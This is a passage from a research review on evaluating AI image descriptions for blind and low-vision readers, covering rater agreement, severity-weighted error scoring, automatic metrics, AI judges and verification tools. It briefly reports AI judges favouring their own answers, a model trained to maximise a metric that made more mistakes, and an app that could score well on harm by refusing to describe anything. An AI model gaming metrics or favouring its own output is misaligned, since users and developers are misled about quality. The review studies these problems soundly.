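In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, two annotators agreed slightly less often, 88% of the time, but their kappa was much higher, at 0.73. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 56%, so simply giving the more common answer would have helped them far less. Garg and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that works for more than two raters, and reached 0.859 on 200 captions before dividing up the rest.

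Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. In the study by Do and colleagues, 12 of the 13 editors left the false 45-degree turn in the origami description, so two editors picked at random would have agreed 85% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes, which occur when an error is hard to see or when raters all lack the same knowledge or have all read the same draft.

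Raters can also agree closely because their instructions define the task narrowly. In the audit by Panda and colleagues, two annotators judged 120 descriptions, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.88. Their task was to decide whether the second description of a person added unsupported claims to the first, so they could agree perfectly without discovering that the first was wrong about the picture. According to the abstract, the annotators had lived experience of disability, but the appendix describes one as experienced with accessibility technology and the other as a sighted language-technology practitioner. Their agreement is not evidence that disabled people would judge the descriptions the same way.

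A majority vote doesn't solve the problem either. If each rater independently has a 1 in 13 chance of catching an error, a majority of three will catch it less than 2% of the time. If a single objection triggers a second look, the three will catch it about 21% of the time, but there will also be more false alarms to investigate.

A developer can find out what sighted raters miss by planting errors in the descriptions, as with blind readers, but letting the raters see the image. The test should include altered doses, altered angles and deleted warnings, because a rater who catches every altered dose may still miss most errors of the other two kinds.

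## Dividing the judgement between sighted and blind raters

Sighted raters can check a description against its image, and blind readers know what they need from it, so one way to evaluate descriptions is to ask each group only what it can judge and then combine their answers. Researchers have tried several versions of this, and which model ranks highest can depend on who rates what and how the scores are combined.

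### The same rater without and then with the image

The approach that is easiest to organise uses only sighted raters. *Evaluation of Automated Image Descriptions for Visually Impaired Students* (Hoppe, Morris and Ewerth, 2021) presents a questionnaire for untrained volunteers to evaluate descriptions of charts and diagrams from teaching materials. Its 15 questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5, are based on interviews with three people blind from birth, one of whom trains sighted people to write descriptions. A volunteer first reads the description without the image and rates how easy it is to understand and how well it evokes a mental picture. The volunteer then sees the image and rates how complete and correct the description is.

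Each of the nine images had two descriptions, one built from the researchers' templates and one taken from published guidelines as an example of good practice. Volunteers answered the first set of questions about both descriptions before they saw the image. This order matters because people who have seen a chart can't read its description as if they hadn't. The second description they read was probably easier to follow, because they already knew from the first what the chart showed, so the researchers randomised the order of the descriptions.

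Hoppe and colleagues then added up the average answers to all 15 questions, for a maximum of 75. The template descriptions scored within two points of the guideline descriptions for four images, but 9 to 12 points lower for all three node-link diagrams (shapes joined by lines, as in a flow chart). The questionnaire can therefore help identify a weak template, but a false description can still get a high total. A description rated 5 on every question except for a 1 on one question about correctness would score 71, higher than 17 of the 18 descriptions in the study.

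Only six volunteers rated enough descriptions to be included. A bigger problem is that the first half of the questionnaire still uses sighted raters as a proxy for blind and low-vision readers. Kreiss and colleagues found that the two groups' ratings match only moderately, even before the sighted raters see the image. Hoppe and colleagues say that visually impaired users need to confirm the procedure.

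### Facts from sighted raters, usefulness from blind teachers

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Sightation Counts*, divided the judging between sighted and blind raters. They had two models describe about 5,000 school science diagrams. Each model wrote two descriptions of a diagram, one directly and one using a guide, which was a set of questions and answers about the diagram that a model had generated first. Thirty sighted people rated 3,992 of these descriptions, usually three people to each. With the diagram in view, they judged how factual, informative, succinct and "diverse" a description was, where "diverse" meant that it explained the diagram in more than one way. They could mark a description down for a true statement if the diagram didn't support it.

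The researchers used these ratings to train two smaller models, with 2 billion (2B) and 7 billion (7B) parameters. Eight BLV teachers at schools for the blind, all with the most severe grade of visual impairment, then rated descriptions from the text alone. The researchers asked them to judge succinctness, diversity and usefulness, but not whether the descriptions were true. The teachers rated three kinds of usefulness: as a summary, for answering multiple-choice questions about the diagram, and for answering open-ended ones.

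The paper reports the results as effect sizes (Cohen's d), the difference between two average ratings divided by their pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The table compares the trained models with the original ones.

| Rated by BLV teachers | 2B, training and guide | 7B, training and guide | 2B, training alone | 7B, training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
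| Succinctness | −0.09 | 1.69 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Diversity | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Useful as a summary | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Useful for multiple-choice questions | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.54 |
| Useful for open-ended questions | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.01 | −0.74 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.17 |

The full method improved the smaller model by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and the larger by 0.58. But the larger model improved mainly in succinctness, and its average gain across the three kinds of usefulness was only 0.24. Training alone reduced the larger model's usefulness by an average of 0.38.

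Even these figures need caution because, according to the appendix, the BLV teachers never rated an original model's description side by side with one from the trained version of the same model. The effect sizes in the table therefore compare ratings from different sets, and Kang and colleagues warn that raw averages are comparable only within a set. For the smaller model with the full method, the raw averages moved in the opposite direction to the effect sizes on all three kinds of usefulness. The paper's introduction also reports a usefulness gain of 1.67 standard deviations for this model, far above any usefulness figure in the table.

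The pairs that teachers compared directly are better evidence, and we can also use them to test sighted people's estimates. Sighted teachers from schools for the blind (nine according to the text, ten according to a table) rated how useful descriptions from the same pairs of systems would be to BLV people. They had taught for 6.5 to 33 years, so they should be better at this than almost any other sighted raters. The next table shows the changes in their average estimate and in the BLV teachers' ratings, averaged over the three kinds of usefulness.

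| Change to the description | Sighted teachers' estimate | BLV teachers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Guide added to GPT-4o mini | +0.05 | +0.24 |
| Guide added to original 2B model | +0.05 | −0.04 |
| Guide added to trained 2B model | +0.16 | +0.71 |
| Guide added to original 7B model | −0.40 | +0.07 |
| Guide added to trained 7B model | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Original 72B model replaced by trained 7B model with guide | −0.37 | +0.65 |
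| Original 7B model replaced by trained 2B model with guide | −0.37 | +0.15 |

The two groups moved in the same direction in only three of the seven comparisons. Several of the changes are small enough to be chance, and with eight BLV teachers for seven comparisons, each result probably depends on one or two people. Still, the sixth comparison is a choice a developer might face. The sighted teachers would have kept the large model, and the BLV teachers would have switched to the small one, which is also much cheaper to run.

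The BLV teachers' ratings alone don't settle which descriptions help BLV people. The sighted teachers also found the small model's descriptions less informative (2.95 against 3.33), although about equally factual, while the BLV teachers found them much more succinct (4.55 against 3.60). If a short, clear description leaves out the one part of the diagram that an exam question asks about, a BLV teacher can't know that from the text and may well rate it as useful for answering questions.

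A simple way to find out would be to have BLV people answer multiple-choice questions about the diagrams from the descriptions alone. The collection the diagrams come from includes 15,000 such questions, which Kang and colleagues did not use. The share of correct answers would measure how useful the descriptions are, so nobody would have to guess.

### Blind people's criteria in sighted hands

A handful of blind and low-vision (BLV) participants can't rate thousands of descriptions. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* describes VL-GuideData, a dataset for which BLV people supplied the rating criteria and sighted people applied them. The descriptions answer requests such as "Enter the store named…", based on a photo of a street or room.

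Six blind and low-vision participants first rated AI answers for fear, actionability (whether they could act on the answer), sufficiency, conciseness and overall quality. Four people, including two of the original six, then judged revised answers. Participants wanted a fixed format with concrete directions and distances, without generic warnings to watch out for cars.

The researchers accepted that sighted annotators cannot judge how afraid a BLV person would be, so they rewrote the criteria for 25 sighted annotators as things to check against the photo:

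| BLV participants rated | Sighted annotators rated |
|---|---|
| Fear | Safety; absence of hallucination |
| Actionability | Accuracy of directions; accuracy of distances |
| Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Conciseness | Conciseness |
| Overall quality | Overall quality |

A fear rating on its own rewards false reassurance, because a walker would feel less afraid even if a description falsely said that the road was clear. Rating visible hazards and fabrications instead avoids this problem.

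But the new criteria leave out whatever depends on the walker. Two accurate descriptions of the same crossing can mention the same hazards, yet one may leave a person too nervous to set out because it doesn't say where the kerb is. The photo also doesn't show how well the person knows the street or how they travel. None of the eight participants named a guide dog among their main navigation aids, so even the original criteria may not suit people who use one. The researchers dropped fear as a criterion partly because the early answers already reduced it, but that finding came from six people, and the annotators rated answers produced by a different prompt.

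Keeping both measures would be better. Sighted annotators could remove the descriptions that miss a hazard or invent a safe path, and blind and low-vision participants could then say how confident the rest make them feel.

Sufficiency has the opposite problem, because the researchers left it unchanged. Sighted annotators had to judge whether an answer gave a BLV person all the information needed to complete the task, which they are badly placed to know. This criterion also had the strongest correlation with their overall rating. The overall scores may therefore largely reflect sighted people's idea of what BLV walkers need, and so may VL-Guide-S, the automatic scorer trained on VL-GuideData.

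The instructions also have annotators count errors without weighing their severity. An answer gets 5 for directions if all of them are right, 4 if one is wrong and 3 if two are wrong. An answer that sends someone left into traffic instead of right onto the pavement could get a 4, while one that misplaces two shops gets a 3. The safety criterion may not catch the dangerous error, because it mainly concerns whether a BLV person could safely carry out the actions in the answer, and "turn left" is normally a safe action. Annotators rated most answers entirely safe and actionable, although directions and distances were often wrong. The researchers warn that a single spatial error can be a critical risk.

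### Asking about accuracy or plausibility

*VideoA11y* asked sighted viewers, professional describers, and blind and low-vision viewers the same questions about how descriptive, objective, accurate and clear a description was. Seven professionals compared the system's descriptions of 47 videos with ones written by the research team, and preferred the system's for 33. The 40 blind and low-vision viewers compared the system's descriptions of other videos with novices' descriptions, and preferred the system's in 180 of 200 choices. They rated the system's descriptions 8.09 out of 10 for accuracy and the novices' 5.59.

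The researchers treat the blind and low-vision viewers' scores as further evidence that the descriptions are accurate, because these viewers were good at noticing conflicts with the soundtrack. But the soundtrack can expose only some errors. Viewers could not tell from it, for example, that a shirt described as red is blue. The system also led by a similar margin on all four questions, between 2.5 and 3.1 points, as one would expect if viewers' overall impressions influenced every answer.

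One BLV viewer preferred the system's description of a crying man because it said he was crying "playfully", a word the novice left out. The viewer is the right person to say that this word changes the whole scene, but someone who can see the man's face needs to judge whether it is true.

Professional describers can see the video and know how to write descriptions, so they may notice omissions that an ordinary sighted viewer would miss. In two of the videos, for example, the human descriptions explained the purpose of an action better than the system's did. But the professionals and the BLV viewers judged the system against different human descriptions, so their results don't show whether the two groups would have agreed.

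Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, separated accuracy from plausibility more carefully. They built a browser extension that gives GPT-4V relevant text from the web page along with the image, so it can write "Himalayas" instead of "mountain range". Two researchers who didn't know which method had produced each description checked the accuracy of 708 sentences against 24 images. Twelve people who were totally blind or had only light perception rated descriptions of six of the images for quality, relevance, ease of imagining and plausibility.

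The share of accurate sentences was similar whether or not the model had the web page's text, but the average plausibility rating rose from 3.27 to 3.75 out of 5 when it did. If the form had called the plausibility question "accuracy", the study would probably have reported an improvement in accuracy that the check against the images doesn't support.

One participant said they trusted a description more because the web page mentioned some of the same details. But the system had taken those details from the page, so the match was not independent confirmation. If a holiday listing mentions a basketball hoop that isn't in the photo, and the description repeats this, a reader who checks the description against the listing will believe the error more strongly. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel warn that such errors may be more believable and therefore riskier, even if less frequent.

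Relevance was the only quality both groups judged, because the researchers expected sighted and BLV people to disagree about it. A single mistake made a whole sentence inaccurate, so describing a cabinet as having three doors instead of four counts as much as saying that water has reached a window when the water is still below it.

### The precedent of captions for deaf viewers

Researchers who evaluate automatic captions face the same division. A deaf viewer can't compare a caption with the speech, but anyone can compare it with a transcript written by a hearing person. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the transcript.

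Word error rate counts every word equally. Suppose a pharmacist in a video says, "So take the tablets in the morning." One caption leaves out "so", and another replaces "morning" with "evening". Each has one error in seven words, a rate of 14%, but only the second could make someone take the tablets at the wrong time.

Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*, proposed a measure that gives more weight to errors in important words and to substitutions that change the meaning. In a test with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, participants preferred the caption that scored better on the new measure when two captions had the same word error rate. Their usability ratings also correlated more strongly with the new measure than with word error rate. Kafle and Huenerfauth used a transcript to identify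 the wrong words and the participants' judgements to check the weights.

The same approach can work for image descriptions. Sighted raters list each error with the correct version, for example "the description says 8 mg, the label says 6 mg". BLV people then judge how much each error would matter for a particular purpose. They can do this without seeing the image because they have both the error and the correction.

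Omissions are harder to handle in image descriptions than in speech captions, because captions can be checked against a full transcript, but no list contains everything in a picture. Researchers can ask BLV people beforehand what they need to know, as Garg and colleagues did for product photos. Alternatively, sighted raters can list the main details that a description left out, and BLV people can mark the ones they would have wanted, although any detail the sighted raters overlook will still be missing.

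### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose two apps describe the same photo of a medicine box on a bedside table, and each description makes ten claims. App A gives the dose as 8 mg instead of 6 mg and gets everything else right. App B gets the dose right but says that the pine table is oak, the grey lamp is white and the striped curtains are plain. Sighted raters score A at 90% for accuracy and B at 70%. BLV readers who don't know about the errors give both descriptions 80% for usefulness.

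The simplest method is to average the accuracy and usefulness scores. App A then gets 85% and app B 75%, so the app with the wrong dose ranks higher. In an average, ten extra points of usefulness cancel ten lost points of accuracy, which is a particular problem when readers rate a description as useful because of a false detail.

A pass mark for accuracy avoids this trade-off. Only descriptions that meet it go on to BLV readers, who then decide which is most useful. This saves the readers time and spares them false information. But a pass mark of 80% would let app A through and reject app B, so the rule has to depend on the kind of claim. For example, it could reject any description with a wrong dose, a wrong allergen or a false statement about traffic. App A would then fail and app B would pass, provided that sighted raters notice the wrong dose.

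A pass mark says little about how to compare the errors it allows. Expected harm covers these too. For each error i, let pᵢ be the probability that the reader relies on it and sᵢ its severity if they do. The expected harm H is the sum of these products:

H = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Suppose readers would rely on the dose only 20% of the time, because they usually check it elsewhere, but on each detail about the decor 90% of the time. Let a wrong dose have a severity of 100 and each decor error a severity of 1:

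| | Errors | Probability of reliance | Severity of each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 1 wrong dose | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| App B | 3 decor errors | 0.9 | 1 | 2.7 |

App A's single error does more than seven times as much expected harm as app B's three. The severities are invented, but the ranking holds as long as a wrong dose is more than 13.5 times as severe as a decor error (2.7 divided by 0.2).

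The choice of severity weights matters more when a developer compares error rates over many descriptions. Suppose that, per 1,000 descriptions, readers of model C rely on 5 wrong doses and 100 decor errors, and readers of model D rely on 1 wrong dose and 600 decor errors. If a wrong dose has a severity of 100 and a decor error has a severity of 1, the expected harm is 600 for model C and 700 for model D. If the severity of a wrong dose is 200 instead, the expected harm is 1,100 for model C and 800 for model D, so model D is better. The models tie when that severity is 125, and a developer should report this figure as well as which model is better at the chosen severity.

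Severe errors can also dominate the total when they are too rare for a small test to find. If sighted raters check 300 descriptions and find no wrong dose, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10 wrong doses per 1,000 descriptions (the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). With a severity of 200 each, those 10 errors would add 2,000 to the expected harm if readers relied on all of them, more than the total for either model. A test for dangerous errors should therefore include far more medicine labels than people photograph in an ordinary week.

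An app can score well on expected harm by refusing to describe anything, since it then never states anything false. Developers can prevent this by counting omissions, such as a missing dose, as errors with their own severity, and by reporting BLV readers' usefulness ratings next to the harm score.

### Who should set the weights

The people who rely on the descriptions should decide how much each error matters, because severity depends on what they do with the information. In the study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel, 10 of the 12 participants preferred the description of an image from an online sofa listing that concentrated on the sofa. The other two valued details about the room, and one explained that these helped in judging how the sofa would go with other furniture. A developer might give every background error a severity of 1, but such an error could lead that shopper to make an expensive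 mistake.

BLV users don't have to supply the medical facts, because a pharmacist can judge whether 8 mg instead of 6 mg is dangerous for a particular drug. BLV users can say whether they would act on the number, how they would normally check it, and how much risk they would accept to avoid waiting for sighted help.

A five-point scale is a poor way to collect these weights because its top score is only five times its lowest, and a wrong dose may be hundreds of times worse than a wrong lamp colour. Researchers can get better weights from a trade-off question, such as how many wrong colours per 1,000 descriptions a person would accept to avoid one wrong dose. A person who answers 300 gives a wrong dose 300 times the weight of a wrong colour.

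People will disagree about how much weight an error should get, and averaging their answers can hide those most at risk. Suppose one person in 20 has a severe nut allergy and weights a wrong ingredient at 1,000, while the other 19 weight it at 10. The average is 59.5 and the median is 10, both far too low for the person with the allergy. For errors that could seriously injure even a few users, a strict pass mark is safer than any weight. Developers can then use expected harm to rank the descriptions that pass, and they should publish the weights with the list of errors so that people with other priorities can recalculate the ranking.

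## Automatic scores and AI judges in place of raters

Human ratings take a long time to collect. In *PoSh* (Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), sighted students took 18 minutes on average to mark the errors in one long image description, while a program scored a description about every two seconds. Developers who want to test a model after every change therefore use automatic scores.

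Every automatic score measures a description against a standard. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE compare the description with ones that people wrote, while CLIPScore compares it with the image. An AI judge is a model that applies written criteria to the description, with or without access to the image.

### Overlap with human-written descriptions

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE come from research on machine translation and summarisation. They compare a description with references, which are descriptions people wrote for the same image. BLEU counts how many of the description's single words and runs of two to four words also appear in the references, and penalises descriptions that are shorter than the references. METEOR matches single words, accepts synonyms and takes some account of word order. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the description and a reference contain in the same order, with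 or without gaps.

Suppose the only reference for a photo of the medicine box is "a white box of tablets on a table". BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, is the share of a description's words that the reference contains, provided the description is at least as long as the reference:

| Description | Words found in the reference | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|
| a white box of tablets on a table | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
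| a white box of 6 mg tablets on a table | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| a white box of 8 mg tablets on a table | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |

The correct dose lowers the score by 0.20, as much as the wrong dose does. BLEU-2 also counts pairs of adjacent words, and the reference contains only six of the nine pairs in the second description, so the score is √(0.80 × 0.67), or 0.73.

A second reference, "a white box of 6 mg tablets", would raise BLEU-1 to 1.00 for the correct dose and 0.90 for the wrong one. The score therefore depends on whether a reference writer mentioned the dose. *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* warns that such scores often reflect sighted annotators' preferences and may undervalue descriptions that blind readers would find more useful.

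Kapur and Kreiss tested automatic scores on the 68 descriptions that both BLV and sighted people had rated for the 2022 Wikipedia study. They scored each description against the others for the same image and article, using METEOR, ROUGE-L and four versions of BLEU. All six scores correlated more strongly with sighted ratings than with BLV ratings. None correlated significantly with length, although BLV participants tended to prefer longer descriptions.

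They also pooled the references for each image across articles, so a description for the sculpture article could be scored against references written for the gazebo article. Correlations with BLV ratings mostly fell, while several of those with sighted ratings rose. This fits the other evidence that context matters more to BLV readers, but the results varied a lot between scores. METEOR and ROUGE-L, for example, correlated better with both groups' ratings without pooling.

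With only 68 descriptions, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.50, so a modest gap between the groups could be chance. The agreement of all six scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores count many of the same words and their correlations use the same ratings. The sighted averages may also be less noisy, which would raise their correlations with any score. Each description had only four BLV ratings, but the researchers had picked these 68 because they already had the most ratings.

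The finding about length is easier to trust because it follows from how the scores work. Once a description is long enough, adding words that the references lack can only lower its BLEU-1 score, as in the medicine example.

### Match between image and text

CLIPScore needs no references. It uses CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP's developers trained it on pairs of images and texts, so that an image and a text that belong together get vectors pointing in similar directions. If **i** is the vector for the image and **d** the vector for the description, both scaled to length 1, then

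CLIPScore = max(**i** · **d**, 0)

The product **i** · **d** is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The usual version multiplies the result by 2.5, which spreads the scores out without changing their order.

CLIPScore is good at detecting when a description belongs to a completely different image. When Kreiss and colleagues shuffled their descriptions among the images, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.43. But the scores for descriptions paired with the right image did not correlate significantly with anyone's ratings.

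The researchers then added the article as context. If **c** is the vector for the article text, the new score is

**d** · **c** + **d** · **u**, where **u** is **i** − **c** scaled to length 1

The first term raises the score when a description is close to the article's subject, and the second raises it when the description covers what the image adds to the article. Without the scaling, **c** would cancel out and leave the original score. The table shows how the two versions correlate with ratings of overall quality.

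| Raters | CLIPScore | CLIPScore with context |
|---|---|---|
| BLV | 0.075 | 0.201 |
| Sighted, before seeing the image | −0.013 | 0.238 |
| Sighted, after seeing the image | 0.139 | 0.331 |

Context improved the automatic scores' agreement with both groups' ratings, but more so for sighted raters. A correlation of 0.201 explains only 4% of the variation in BLV ratings, while length in characters alone explained 15%.

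Counting characters is still not a good test, because a score can agree with BLV ratings without detecting any errors. Kreiss and colleagues also tried SPURTS, which scores only the style of the text, so a description gets the same score whatever image it accompanies. SPURTS scores still correlated significantly with BLV participants' overall ratings, mostly because SPURTS favours long descriptions.

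CLIP also crops images to the centre and cuts texts off after 77 tokens, so a dose at the edge of the photo or at the end of a long description may not affect the score.

### Spoiled descriptions that score higher

In *ContextRef*, Kreiss and colleagues tested the context version of CLIPScore and several newer alternatives on their 204 Wikipedia descriptions. Nearly all correlated at about 0.4 with the ratings sighted people gave after seeing the image. They then made each example worse in up to ten ways and checked whether the scores fell, as they always should.

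No score passed every test. The table shows how often two of the scores fell, before and after extra training on spoiled examples and human ratings. Frozen measures how predictable the text is to a language model, given the image and context. Each percentage is based on at most 41 descriptions.

| Change | CLIPScore with context | After training | Frozen | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of another image | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
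| Context from another image | 43.9% | 48.8% | 58.5% | 65.9% |
| Common errors, such as a wrong colour | 89.3% | 89.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| Different names or dates | 76.2% | 81.0% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 80.5% | 100% | 2.4% | 19.5% |
| Whole description repeated | 65.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers' version of CLIPScore, which they designed to use context, scored only 18 of 41 descriptions lower when given the wrong context, no better than chance. Its higher correlations in 2022 are therefore weak evidence that it measures relevance. Frozen never penalised a repeated description, because repeated text is easy to predict.

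Altered names and dates are the changes most like a wrong dose, and CLIPScore missed about a quarter of them. The extra training fixed several problems but not the one with context, and it lowered CLIPScore's correlation with human ratings from 0.36 to 0.30.

### Judges that learn from sighted people

AI judges can follow longer and more specific criteria than CLIPScore can. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* presents VL-Guide-S, a vision-language model with an added layer that outputs scores instead of text. The researchers trained it first on general collections of human scores for images and texts, and then on about 1,570 answers to navigation requests, scored by GPT-4o mini. These apparently included answers that GPT-4o mini had itself polished. The researchers tested VL-Guide-S against the sighted annotators' scores from VL-GuideData.

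Kendall's tau measures agreement between two raters. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The best version of VL-Guide-S reached 0.593 on a standard set of captions, or the same order for about 80% of pairs, but those captions were not meant for blind and low-vision readers.

The appendix compares simpler scores with direct ratings from the BLV pilot studies. A small early version of VL-Guide-S reached 0.103, which means it ordered about 55% of pairs the same way the raters did. CLIPScore got −0.023, although it had reached 0.512 on the standard captions. A version of CLIP for longer texts got only 0.027, so cutting off long answers doesn't explain the drop. The ratings came from eight people, so the ranking of these scores means little, but the results give no reason to assume that a score that agrees with sighted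 raters will also agree with BLV raters.

PoSh scores a long description by breaking it and an expert-written reference into scene graphs, which list the objects in a text, their attributes and the relations between them. From "a man in blue robes pours water", it would extract the man, the robes, their colour, the water and the pouring. A language model then checks whether each element appears in the other text. Elements found only in the new description count as mistakes, and elements found only in the reference count as omissions.

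Ananthram and colleagues tested PoSh on artworks from the US National Gallery of Art, using reference descriptions that follow the gallery's accessibility guidelines. They recruited 24 sighted art history students, who marked individual errors in 300 descriptions and compared 600 pairs. PoSh matched the students' overall verdict on 70.7% of pairs, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5 and 67.3% for GPT-4o. The students agreed only moderately with each other, which limits how closely any score can match their verdicts.

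PoSh was much worse at finding the exact words that were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random guesses. PoSh also doesn't use the image, so it has the same problem as BLEU in the medicine example. If the reference leaves out the dose, a correct "6 mg" counts as a mistake. This should happen less often with the gallery's references, which average about 250 words.

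The researchers also trained a model to get high PoSh scores. In 40 comparisons with a conventionally trained version, graduate students found that this model's descriptions left out much less but contained more mistakes. Overall, the students slightly preferred them. BLV readers would benefit from the extra details but might not notice the extra mistakes. Ananthram and colleagues acknowledge that involving BLV people directly would strengthen the work.

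Testing judges against sighted ratings can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. In the earlier invented example of models that write short and long descriptions, the BLV and sighted averages correlated at 0.89. A judge that reproduced the BLV averages would correlate at 0.89 with the sighted averages, while one that reproduced the sighted averages would correlate at 1. The developer would pick the second judge, which prefers the model that BLV readers like less.

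### Errors that judges miss

An AI judge that can see the image may also misread it. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI judges on answers about videos, mostly for tasks such as walking outdoors or finding things indoors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one of 12 kinds of failure into a correct answer, and each judge had two guesses to identify which kind. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%. The five open models scored 14.9% to 24.6%, while two random guesses would succeed 16.7% of the time. Omissions were among the hardest failures to identify.

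A judge may notice that something is wrong without naming the right category, so these figures are not detection rates. In a simpler test, the judges chose between a correct answer and its spoiled version, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-5.4 chose the correct answer both times for 65.4% of pairs and the spoiled answer both times for about 21%. For the rest, its choice depended on the order.

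GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the dataset's reference answer in 94.2% of pairs. Its answers may have been better in some of those pairs, but a developer who uses the same model to write and judge descriptions has no way to tell how many of its choices are deserved.

A model that checks its own description is also likely to repeat its visual mistakes. If it read a blurred 6 as an 8 when describing a label, it may well do so again when checking the description. A different model is safer only if it fails on different photos, and all four models that Garg and colleagues tested failed on the same blurred Mucinex box. Ananthram and colleagues relied on human-written references partly because such shared failures could endanger users.

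Zhao and colleagues gave the judges a fixed order of checks and extra evidence from tools that detect objects and estimate distances. This raised GPT-5.4's success at naming a single failure by only 2 to 6 percentage points. Two blind or low-vision participants then compared answers revised with feedback from judges with and without this help. In 40 comparisons, they preferred the answers based on the assisted judges' feedback 67.5% of the time and those based on the unassisted judges' feedback 17.5% of the time. The researchers didn't ask them to verify the visual content, so this is preliminary evidence of usefulness, not of accuracy.

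### A written standard against BLV preferences

Psychias and Gao (2026) provide a larger comparison with BLV raters in *AD4EDU*, although it concerns audio description of university lectures. They compiled 45 rules, 24 from professional guidelines and 21 of their own for problems specific to lectures. GPT-5.5 then judged descriptions against a shortened version of these rules. Its overall scores favoured one description in 72% of the 250 pairs that differed on one type of rule, and 88.3% of those choices were correct. This is probably the best case, since the planted faults matched the judge's categories.

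Four BLV raters independently compared 400 pairs, including these 250. Descriptions that followed the rules did not necessarily match their preferences, especially on length. The rules tie length to the pauses in the lecture, but the raters heard each description on its own, so they never heard one run into the lecturer's speech. This may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a judge can apply a written standard accurately and rate highly a description that BLV listeners don't want.

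However, agreement with BLV raters is the right goal for only some rules. Psychias and Gao also include pairs in which one description is less faithful to the slide. A judge that copied BLV raters' choices between two plausible versions would also copy their mistakes. Developers should test a judge's judgments of length and clarity against BLV preferences, and its judgments of accuracy against verified facts.

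### Simulated low-vision raters

Some researchers ask a model to play a disabled participant, with a prompt such as "You have low vision." *Telling Is Not Seeing* (Chen, 2026) compared such personas with measurements from 56 people with low vision. Each persona included a reader's letter-chart acuity, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol then tried to read sentences at different stated print sizes.

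The models mostly copied the stated acuity. Gemini stopped reading within one chart line of the stated acuity for 50 of the 56 people. But many people with low vision need larger print to read sentences than to read single letters, especially if they have macular disease, which damages the centre of vision. No persona predicted the smallest print a person could read better than simply assuming it equals their letter-chart acuity.

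In another test, Chen gave models either blurred photos or clear photos with a prompt describing the equivalent loss of sight. Gemini's recognition of objects in the blurred photos fell much as it did for four sighted people who saw the same photos. With the clear photos and the description, Gemini still named 98% to 99% of the objects correctly. The description did not affect recognition in any of the 14 models tested.

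Chen also cites a study by Natalie and colleagues, who built personas for 40 people with low vision. GPT-4o's agreement with the person it was simulating was 0.59 with a minimal prompt, and adding information about the person's vision did not change it. Adding one of the person's actual answers raised agreement to 0.70, but this required asking a real participant.

Neither study simulated totally blind people rating image descriptions. A model given the photo of a medicine label can read the dose even if the prompt tells it to act as a blind person. A developer can withhold the photo so that the model has no more visual information than a blind reader. The model can then estimate whether "8 mg" is plausible, but it has no information about the person's usual dose, what the box feels like, or why they asked.

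## Tools that let blind evaluators check a description

A blind person who hears that a label reads 8 mg can check the description by comparing it with another source. Researchers have built tools that offer more descriptions, answers to follow-up questions, a surface to explore by finger, or a score for how well an answer fits the image. These tools expose an error only if the second source doesn't contain the same error. If two models both misread a blurred 6 as an 8, comparing their descriptions won't reveal the mistake.

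### Nine descriptions of one image

*Say It My Way* (2026) reports that some blind users already compare answers across apps when accuracy matters. This takes time, so in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Meng Chen, Akhil Iyer and Amy Pavel automated the comparison. Their prototype gets nine descriptions by sending an image and a question three times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeated runs of one model differ because it picks its words partly at random. The tool can also reword the question. When the researchers asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, it answered that they didn't really, but when asked whether the clothes went well with each other, it called them a fairly standard casual combination.

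The user can read the results in three forms:

- The list shows all nine descriptions in full.
- The merged description joins conflicting claims with "or", as in a coffee table with a marble or glass or wood top. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes it by splitting the nine descriptions into single facts and grouping those about the same thing. The user can also hear how many descriptions support each version (here 56%, 33% and 11%) or which models they came from.
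- The summary separates what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only one of them mentions. For a photo of a living room, it reported that Claude saw a bed where Gemini saw an armchair or couch.

Fifteen BLV people tested the prototype. Nine were totally blind, six had some light perception, and all had used AI descriptions before. The researchers picked nine difficult images: three that models tend to misread (such as maps and charts), three poor photos, and three that called for an opinion. Each participant got a single description for three images, the list for another three, and the merged description with the summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed false, speculative or a matter of opinion. The researchers then checked these claims against the images.

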